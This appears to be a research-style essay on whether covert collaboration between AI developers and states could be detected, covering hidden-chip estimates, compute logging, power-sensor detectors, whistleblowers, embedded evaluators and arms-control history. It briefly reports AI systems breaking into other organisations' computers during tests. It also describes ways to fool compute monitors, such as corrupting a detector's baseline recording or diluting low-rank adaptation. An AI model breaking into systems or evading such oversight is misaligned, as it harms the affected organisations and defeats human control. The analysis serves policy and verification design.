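The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more detailed estimate for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly and inspect each other's data centres. In a supplement, a member of the group estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's computing power if it prepared competently for a year before the agreement and the United States got no unambiguous evidence of cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, gives a median of about 0.5%. Its author thinks the figure for a secret American project would be similar but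 has studied that less closely.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, is less optimistic. It says that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in enormous data centres and the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5% is three times the median and slightly above the top of the supplement's range.

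A small percentage of the world's chips can still be a lot of computing power. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 0.5% would be a million, although in its narrative the secret project has about 500,000. To rule out a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of the world's total if it were 20 million, and 99.95% if it were 200 million. Verification therefore gets harder each year that companies keep adding chips, even if inspectors remain just as good at it.

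*Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk that a covert project would overtake the agreement, or come close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20% over ten years. This is a personal judgement that also depends on how good the secret project's algorithms are and on whether either side would attempt such a project. It shows that someone who thinks inspectors would find nearly all the chips may still not feel safe.

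### How the estimates compare

The table compares the estimates as shares of the 20.2 million total that Koopmanschap and Barten use. For Plan A, it applies the supplement's percentages to that total.

| Estimate | What it counts | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips without a named owner in public data | 4.5 million | 22% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips still unaccounted for after more tracing | About 1 million | 5% |
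| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 | 1.4% to 7.9%, median 3.3% |
| MIRI researcher | Unmonitored chips under a strict treaty | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% |
| Plan A supplement | Chips that China could divert before a treaty | 20,000 to 280,000, median 100,000 | 0.1% to 1.4%, median 0.5% |

The estimates are lower when the searchers are more powerful. Researchers with public data cannot name an owner for about a fifth of the chips, while the last two rows assume inspectors, company records and help from intelligence agencies. No one has tested how well such a search would work. The last two estimates also come from supporters of the treaties in question, and a treaty is easier to defend if few chips would escape. Still, even the lowest figure in the table, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is too much to ignore.

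What a hidden stock of that size could do depends on the job. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposed agreements. The limits on training a new model range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and one proposal limits further training of an existing model to 10²³. Epoch AI rates an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If chips achieve 40% of that in practice, which is a rough assumption, the jobs would take about this long:

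| Size of the job | With 100 H100-equivalents | With 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | 15 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁴ operations | 5 months | 1.5 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 4 years | 15 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 400 years | 4 years |

A site near the limit of what satellites can detect would therefore take years to train a model at the top of this range, but could do a lot of further work on an existing model in an afternoon. If the developer supplies the model, the part of the work that needs the most computing power is already done.

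### Why finding every chip would not settle the question

Investigators with a complete map of the world's AI chips would still not know what those chips were doing. Google has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents in Omaha, for example, but Epoch AI lists the site's user as Google DeepMind and marks this "speculative". Its researchers say they often can't tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it, because developers rent capacity from cloud companies under terms that neither side publishes.

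Secret work for a state could also run on publicly known machines. A thousand chips would be only 0.5% of the Omaha site. Unit 8200 stored intercepted calls in Microsoft's publicly known data centres in the Netherlands, and a satellite survey could not have revealed the arrangement. To detect such work, investigators would have to monitor what known chips are used for. Most proposals for verifying AI treaties address this separate problem.

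Much of the covert work would need few chips, and handing over a copy of a model's weights needs almost no computing power. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers, and an agency could run a secretly modified model on those for a small group of analysts. Sixteen H100s is also the smallest amount of computing power that any of the proposed agreements listed by Koopmanschap and Barten would monitor. The MIRI researcher cites early findings that about two thirds of recent advances in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

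A search for hidden chips is likely to detect some kinds of collaboration and very unlikely to detect others. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer and a state are collaborating covertly, and that one in ten such collaborations would need an undeclared site big enough for satellites to find. If a perfect survey finds no such site, the probability of collaboration falls only to 18.4%. But suppose the investigator thinks there is a 2% chance that the two have secretly built a site with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a survey with an 80% chance of finding such a site finds nothing, that probability falls to 0.4%. The second result would be useful, as long as it was not reported as the probability of covert collaboration of any kind.

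If investigators found an undeclared data centre full of AI chips, they would still need other evidence that a developer was collaborating with a state. The data centre might belong to a government working alone, a smuggler with commercial customers, or a company hiding its plans from competitors.

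## Verification schemes proposed for AI and the tests of them

Researchers have proposed many ways to check what AI chips are doing, mainly so that rival governments could trust each other to obey a future treaty. Such a treaty might cap the size of new models or require safety tests before release. It would probably not forbid developers from working secretly for their own governments, so most of these schemes are designed to monitor AI development rather than the ties between developers and states. Some of their tools could still detect certain kinds of covert work.

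### Four goals and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework into four verification goals. For declared work, inspectors need to confirm that a developer produced its models and outputs in the way it claims, and that these comply with the rules, for example by passing a safety test. They also need to confirm that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

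Baker and colleagues take the lowest detection probability among the four goals as the probability for the whole scheme, because a cheater would target the goal that inspectors are worst at verifying. They add that this rule does not cover someone who spreads out small violations, for instance by using a little spare capacity in a declared data centre and a little more in a hidden one.

They then describe six layers of verification, each of which would address all four goals.

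| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep tamper-resistant logs of what they run | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, and a trusted cluster repeats parts of the declared work | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
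| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informers, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six layers, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. That may be too optimistic if a state is hiding violations. A state that kept a building secret from inspectors would keep their taps and sensors out of it and would also staff it with people it trusted, so one decision would weaken several layers at once.

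The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 2,000 H100s running for two months could do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 80 times the 10²³ operations at which one proposed treaty would limit further training of an existing model, so a developer could adapt a model for an intelligence agency many times without the scheme covering the work. Baker and colleagues accept this limit partly because checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on ordinary computer owners. They think only chip security features and network taps might work for verifying small-scale use of a frontier model. They list limits on military models among the rules inspectors could verify, but note that small systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

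In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the cheaters will be well-resourced states. They consider how to locate chips, how to show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and how to confirm that a model under evaluation is genuine. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. They also argue that access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras now, if governments let them.

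One proposed method could be a good check on AI development but useless against covert collaboration. Inspectors would connect perhaps 128 chips closely to each other but leave them only a narrow link to the outside. The link would carry text to and from users but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange when many of them train a model together. This might well stop a secret training run spread across many sites, but it would not stop an agency from secretly sending questions to a developer's model, which requires only text.

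*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) comes closer to addressing covert collaboration. It supposes a treaty that bans research towards superintelligent AI, and names highly competent secret state projects as one of three threats. Eight of its 28 mechanisms target covert projects, including whistleblowers, spying, interviews, international search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations. None of the eight relies on monitoring chips. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would work best against hidden projects, and automated review of code and model use would work best at declared companies.

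Baker and colleagues are less sure about the layers that rely on people, which they call simple but of unclear effectiveness. The difference partly reflects what each scheme is meant to detect. A large training run needs so many chips that hardware checks make sense, but many advances in AI methods needed only a handful. Most covert work for a state would be closer in size to the research that Scher wants to detect.

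### Logging the work and re-running a sample

Several proposals rely on "compute accounting", in which a data centre's owner must show how it used all of its chips' time. In a simplified version, inspectors would check a developer's declared cluster of 1,000 chips as follows.

1. They count the chips and make sure that nobody removes or adds any. Over 30 days the chips have 720,000 chip-hours available.
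2. The developer logs every job, including the code, data, settings, number of chip-hours and saved copies of the model at regular points. It gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of each record, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The developer keeps the records secret but can no longer rewrite them.
3. The inspectors choose parts of the log at random. A secure cluster that both sides trust repeats the work and checks that the result matches the developer's next saved copy.
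4. They add up the chip-hours and see whether enough time is left over for a violation.

Suppose the log has 10,000 parts, of which 1% are false. If the inspectors re-run 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false part, provided that re-running a false part exposes it. Now suppose the log shows 500,000 chip-hours of training and 180,000 spent answering customers, and the developer says the chips were idle for the remaining 40,000. Those 40,000 are less than 6% of the total but enough for about 10²³ operations of further training. The inspectors would need a meter or camera good enough to confirm that the chips were idle.

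Checking work by repeating it is difficult because the same job can give slightly different results when chips round numbers differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for models that are answering questions. Such a model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the method has a trusted copy use the same random choices and measures how far the provider's tokens depart from the copy's predictions. The researchers tried to detect providers that had stored a model's numbers at a much lower precision than claimed. Given 300 tokens from an honest provider and 300 from a cheating one, the method would rate the cheating provider as the more suspicious of the two over 99.9% of the time.

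An auditor might use a similar method to check whether the model on a military network is the public version. A secretly modified model would probably produce different tokens. But the auditor would need a sample of the military's questions and the model's answers, which the military would almost certainly classify.

Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that hashes and timestamps all of this traffic, so that the owner can later show that the traffic matches its declared jobs. If the device worked, a developer that sent a model's weights to an agency over the network would have to explain the transfer. The device is still a schematic design, and it would miss a copy carried out on a drive. The paper does not cover undeclared computers.

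Even a perfectly accurate log might not reveal covert collaboration, because it could describe the work truthfully without naming the customer. A developer could enter an intelligence agency's job as "customer fine-tuning, 5,000 chip-hours", with the real code and data, and pass every re-run. To reveal the collaboration, the log would have to name the customer, and an auditor would have to check the name against contracts and payments.

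If the data were classified, the state would also refuse to send them to a cluster shared with foreign inspectors. A treaty could exempt secret jobs, but then the developer could claim the exemption for any job. A better compromise might be to exempt a fixed share of chip time. With a 1% share in the example above, the developer could use the equivalent of ten chips running all month for work that nobody else sees. This would limit the amount of hidden work but would not show what it was.

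### Tests of prototypes

Some tests of sensors have been promising, but all were small. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. The chip ran a model with 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than the trillion-parameter systems mentioned earlier. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle), and it flagged anything that looked different.

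The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson tried to disguise the training by methods such as alternating it with permitted work, running both side by side, varying the timing and lowering the power limit. When run as a continuous monitor, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had alternated with permitted work. The episodes lasted between about five seconds and four minutes, and half of the alarms came within three seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

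One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But if the observed rate held for a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could wait for several alarms on neighbouring chips before acting, but then a cheat could avoid detection by training on chips that aren't next to each other. Nobody will know how well this trade-off works until someone tests the method on a large cluster.

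Earlier detectors learned from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, which also measured current, identified training with 97% accuracy on kinds of model it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips themselves. Both did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises. One involved low-rank adaptation, which modifies an existing model by training a small addition to it and takes little compute. When operators diluted this work, detection fell to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp and to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari. Gargiulo and Kulp raised theirs to at least 98% with a second test. The weakness matters because a developer that wanted to adapt a model quietly for a state would very likely use low-rank adaptation.

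Kimpson's approach has a different weakness. The operator can corrupt the recording of permitted work that sets the alarm threshold. The original recording had 340 windows, about 28 minutes. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds' worth, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training, in which training and permitted work ran side by side without pausing, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could not expose the fault by running some undisguised training as a test, because the detector still flagged more than 99.66% of that. They would have to supervise the original recording closely, with someone present who knew what the chip was running.

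The study also did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise until it fooled the detector, as a state probably would. The detector distinguishes training from permitted work but does not distinguish between customers. If a developer's chips were answering an agency's questions, the current would look like ordinary service, and the detector would probably not flag it.

Most other parts of these schemes are at an earlier stage. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers still have to build or develop the trusted clusters, suitable network taps, and tests that would recognise code or data written to fool a re-run, among other things. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years. In June 2026, Scher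 still listed chip-use verification among the mechanisms that need significant research.

Some doubts would remain even if the hardware worked. Scher and Baker et al. both warn that a government could misuse verification tools for surveillance or repression, and that the tools might leak trade secrets. A state might also reasonably refuse to let a rival attach devices to its most valuable computers, since it would have to trust that the devices did nothing beyond verification. The rival would also have to trust that the host had not tampered with them.

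### Interviews and whistleblower channels

A whistleblower programme for covert work would require no new hardware. It would need a clear list of what staff should report, a channel that neither the company nor the state controlled, protection for informants, and a reason for them to take the risk. Scher suggests modelling the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For informants in greater danger, Scher suggests offering asylum to the whole family.

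The SEC's whistleblower program would not transfer easily to covert AI collaboration. The SEC pays informants a share of the fines, but a state would be unlikely to fine a developer for keeping the state's own secret. A treaty body or foreign government would have to provide the money, and a staff member who accepted it would closely resemble a paid spy.

Investigators would have to corroborate any tip, since rewards also attract false reports. They could ask for the project's name, dates and staff, and check whether travel records or job assignments fit. They could then separately interview the people named, before they had time to agree on a story. If four engineers said they had spent March on a billing system, the investigators could ask each of them what it did and who had ordered it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have a right to interview staff at the sites they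 visit.

A good programme could make a tip much more likely even if few people know the secret. If ten engineers work on a project for two years, raising each one's yearly chance of reporting it from 1% to 5% raises the chance of at least one report from 18% to 64%. Another of Scher's suggestions, a sting that invites researchers to join a fictitious covert project, might provide a rough estimate of the real rates if investigators counted how many researchers reported the approach. The estimate would probably be too high for real projects, because managers choose people they expect to keep quiet. Repeated stings would also damage trust between researchers and inspectors.

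Lie detectors are a weak supplement because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and NSA require them for all their staff. Scher also considers asking at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way, but concludes that this would not work against a highly competent adversary. The statements might still help investigators later, since anyone who had signed a false one would have something to lose when questioned.

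Companies can discourage staff from talking to outsiders even about safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Whoever is right, a programme that relies on employees to report covert work for a state has to overcome such fear and the threat of prosecution for revealing classified information.

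### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. They made these promises, which were unrelated to government work, in response to incidents in which AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and to wider fears that developers might lose control of their models.

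In October, Anthropic went further by giving six employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. The access is roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. This improves on some earlier arrangements. For example, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

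Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR's access. A government that buys AI services is a customer, and a company's lawyers would normally advise on any secret arrangement with it. The exclusions are reasonable for a safety evaluation, but they probably remove the best evidence of covert collaboration. METR's staff might still come across an unexplained version of a model, or a colleague who could not say what he was working on, but they have no mandate to investigate.

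OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their terms.

- Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
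- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

The blogger welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee mentioned a secret government project in passing, Apollo might not be able to publish anything about it. Adapting a model for an agency would also be a far smaller project than the run METR is studying.

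The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, also provides for outside auditors to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The controls concern models' behaviour and their capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The signatories did not mention government contracts in any of the four commitments. The accord is voluntary and does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor could therefore give a company a perfect report without checking whether it works secretly for the US government.

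Who pays the evaluators also matters. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic is paying its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. When evaluators are checking for covert collaboration with a state, the rule ought to cover business with that state too. Accenture has a subsidiary that works for American federal agencies, so it could lose both corporate and government customers by exposing a secret project.

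Outside evaluators know how to conduct a broader inquiry if a company allows one. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it used unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark the conclusions that depended on evidence outsiders couldn't see. An auditor could use the same methods to examine a company's work for governments. It would need records of contracts, payments and staff assignments, and a list of every version of each model, all of which a company could provide voluntarily for its unclassified work. No company appears to have offered this.

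### When the inspecting state is also a party

American developers already let their government test unreleased models. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May in allowing reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The tests cover the models' capabilities and security. If the centre announced that a developer had no covert ties to Washington, few outsiders would be convinced. Its staff might believe the statement even if it were false, because they have no particular reason to know about an intelligence agency's contracts.

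Testing of this kind could even make covert collaboration harder to spot, because it gives officials and engineers a legitimate reason to meet regularly and gives the government early access to models. If a government misused that access for its own operations with the developer's agreement, an outsider would see the same meetings and accounts as before. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the possibility makes those meetings and accounts less useful to an investigator.

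Licensing would also give the state leverage over developers. If a developer needed permission to release each model, officials could hint that permission would come sooner if it helped them quietly. The developer would then have a reason to hide the arrangement and another not to complain about it.

Evaluators may also depend on the state. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the American centre has refocused on national security, and that some independent evaluators have begun to shift their work towards national security bodies too. This makes sense, since those bodies have the expertise and secret information needed to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. But an organisation that relies on a government for data and contracts is poorly placed to report on that government's secrets. The Next Web adds that evaluators and developers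 come from the same pool of talent, and says one man was removed, reportedly because of his connection with a company the administration was fighting. Evaluators who want to keep their jobs may conclude that they should not upset the government.

Secrecy law creates a more basic difficulty. An auditor without a security clearance can't see classified work, and one with a clearance can't tell the public about it. Suppose a cleared auditor would find an existing collaboration 80% of the time, but could disclose it in only one case in ten. If the auditor finds nothing, the auditor's suspicion should fall from 20% to 4.8%. The public gets much less reassurance, because it sees only that the auditor has announced nothing. An existing collaboration would be found and disclosed only 8% of the time, so the public's suspicion should fall from 20% to only 18.7%.

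Auditors could reduce this gap by agreeing beforehand to publish a list of what they were not allowed to examine or report. Companies have accepted similar terms. Apollo may say that OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and METR may dispute redactions. A state, however, could forbid an auditor to reveal even that something was missing. The auditor might then resign or decline to issue the usual report, and readers could infer that something had been withheld. This works only if auditors are known to issue reports whenever they can.

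A public agreement may not bind the state tightly either. A person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* said that Anthropic, while negotiating with the Pentagon, thought the proposed terms did not do enough to stop the department from setting restrictions aside when it considered this necessary. If Anthropic was right, an auditor could not have learned from the contract what the department would do later.

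A foreign or multilateral inspector would avoid several of these problems. Foreign inspectors do not depend on the suspected state for salaries or clearances, and their own government may have intelligence that the state's auditors would never see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, with a joint council, a technical body and support for each side's independent efforts to verify the other's compliance. No group of more than 16 H100-equivalents could operate outside monitored sites, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. A state and a developer trying to build something new in secret would face far stronger scrutiny under this regime than any domestic auditor could provide.

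The suspected state would still influence what inspectors could learn. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews, to protect the researcher from misconduct, and that search warrants might need approval from an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. These are sensible protections against foreign spies and bullying, but an engineer who worked on the state's secret project would be unlikely to admit it in front of one of the state's officials. An official from a neutral country could attend instead, although the state could still punish the engineer once they returned home.

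Inspectors from a rival state might also invent or exaggerate a finding, or use inspections to steal a model. A multilateral team would make both harder, since members from several countries would have to agree on the evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as Iran's nuclear agreement does. But a state that feared theft would then have to choose between exposing its secrets and breaking the treaty, so it might well decline to sign.

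Even honest and capable foreign inspectors would check only what their treaty covers. If they discovered that a developer was secretly tuning a permitted model for its government's police, the treaty might give them no grounds to object and require them to keep the host's information confidential. Their own government might also keep the discovery secret, as the Swiss intelligence service did with Crypto AG. The citizens of the inspected country, who may have the strongest claim to know, would hear nothing from the inspectors.

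To cover covert collaboration directly, a treaty would have to require states to declare their collaboration with developers. Under the nuclear Additional Protocol, states declare certain research that they fund or that others carry out for them. An AI version could require each state to declare the developers that work for it and the total chip time they spend on that work, but not its purpose. Rivals might accept this more readily than a list of military projects, and inspectors could compare the totals with the developers' logs. These declarations would still miss a one-off transfer of a model's weights unless states also agreed to declare every copy they received.

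## How much assurance is enough to say collaboration is ruled out

Any search might miss a covert collaboration, so anyone who wants to say that one is "ruled out" has to decide how large a chance of a miss to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

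### Adequate and effective verification

In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it, as Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. President Reagan's officials thought this was too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even without gaining a military advantage, and that tolerating this would harm the United States politically. They therefore demanded "effective" verification, which also had to catch lesser violations that called for a political response. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* criticized the old standard more harshly, claiming that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant too.

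Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the best-known definition of "effective" verification. He said that if the other side broke the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". This is nearly the same as the old definition of "adequate", and Woolf finds that the two standards were similar in practice. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

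In a December 1987 speech, filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile banned by the INF Treaty. He said that only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal could offer hope of a guarantee, and he did not want Soviet inspectors to have such access in the United States. But he argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing, so the missiles would be of little military use.

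Just over two years later, East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, a type of missile that the treaty banned. According to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the United States had not known that there were any in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union had declared 239 SS-23s and destroyed them under American inspection. It had passed another 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and said it did so before the treaty took effect. The US government concluded that there had been "an undisclosed program of cooperation" and that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty. American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States.

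This case is a warning for AI because the inspectors correctly counted what the Soviets declared, but the missing missiles were with partners outside the treaty. Nitze's argument about training and bases is also less convincing if an ally's army can do the training. It is weaker still for an AI model, because an intelligence agency could test a secretly supplied model on its own servers and teach analysts to use it in an ordinary office.

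Nitze's condition about time is also hard to meet, because a copied model can be used immediately. Daley writes that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model. The condition makes more sense for continuing work. If an agency depended on a developer's engineers for monthly updates, exposing a five-year project after six months could deny the agency most of the benefit.

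How much covert collaboration counts as significant depends on who wants the assurance. A rival government may not care whether a developer secretly built a payroll assistant for an army, but a customer would care if the developer had given an agency a single private conversation. Ford (2009) makes a similar point in *FMCT Verification*. If China had 200 to 300 warheads, secretly making material for 30 more would not entirely upset the strategic balance, but one hidden bomb would matter enormously in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons. A promise to limit military work can therefore be verified with a larger margin of error than a promise to do none.

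Verification could also be considered adequate if the chance of discovery is high enough to deter. Two researchers at Ohio State University took this approach in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). They divided a secret missile programme into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and assumed that American intelligence had a 50% chance of noticing each stage after research. That left a chance of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, that all four would go unnoticed. A secret data centre might have as many detectable stages, including buying chips and building the site. Handing over a model might have only one, so at the same 50% it would go unnoticed half the time. The calculation also assumes that a state that hides one stage is no more likely to hide the others, which seems optimistic.

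A stricter standard is not always better. A 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns that a system designed to catch every violation will produce so many ambiguous signs that it destroys the confidence it should build. It adds that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations judged Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements excellent, while the Reagan administration rejected that judgment on the same evidence. The Reagan administration applied a different standard or started out more suspicious, so more inspections might not have settled the argument.

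### Degrees of certainty in reports, intelligence and law

The US State Department reports each year on whether other countries comply with arms agreements. From 2014 to 2017, the department found Russia "in violation" of the INF Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Officials have used "probable violation" and "likely violation" for weaker cases, and more recently "concerns" when they are not alleging a violation.

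Words like "likely" can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably tested nuclear weapons above an agreed limit. They disagreed about how to convert seismic signals into explosive power, because the geology of the Soviet test site differed from that of the American one in Nevada. Hafemeister, who worked on the question for the State Department, says that Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site and a better correction for geology. An auditor who writes that a collaboration is "likely" should therefore explain which assumption, if wrong, would change the result.

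These grades all express doubt about a violation, so they are less useful for describing a search that found nothing. The department came closer to doing that in January 2023, when it told Congress it could not certify that Russia was complying with New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Russia was refusing inspections, so the department could withhold its assurance without claiming that Russia had too many warheads.

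US intelligence analysts use two separate scales. One expresses how likely something is, with "almost no chance" or "remote" meaning 1% to 5%, "likely" 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. The other expresses confidence as high, moderate or low, according to the quality of the sources and reasoning. Under their rules, analysts should not combine the two in one sentence, since a reader could mistake high confidence in a judgement for a high probability. An auditor could use both scales by reporting that a collaboration is unlikely, then stating separately that confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one company's records.

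High confidence can also be misplaced. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Auditors should give the reasons for their confidence level so that others can check whether it is justified.

Legal standards set the evidence needed to act against someone. In most American civil cases, the claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 50%. Some serious civil claims require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts generally avoid giving a number for either, though people often put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at around 90% or higher. An acquittal does not show that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, if a court thought there was a 40% chance that a developer had secretly helped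 a foreign army, it should reject an ordinary civil claim, but that would not mean it had ruled the collaboration out.

### Who has to prove it

In November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which held that Iraq was in breach of its duty to disarm and gave it a final chance to comply. Iraq had 30 days to provide a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. In effect, the burden was on Iraq to show that it had disarmed. By contrast, when a company is accused, the accuser normally has to prove the charge, and the company wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

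There are good reasons to put the burden on the accused when it controls the records. It can look up a payment in minutes, while an outsider might need years and a lawsuit. If missing records always favoured the accused, it would have a reason to destroy records or never keep them. Iraq had a special duty because it had accepted disarmament terms after a war and then deceived inspectors. A developer could voluntarily accept a similar duty, for example by promising customers in a contract to open its books to an auditor.

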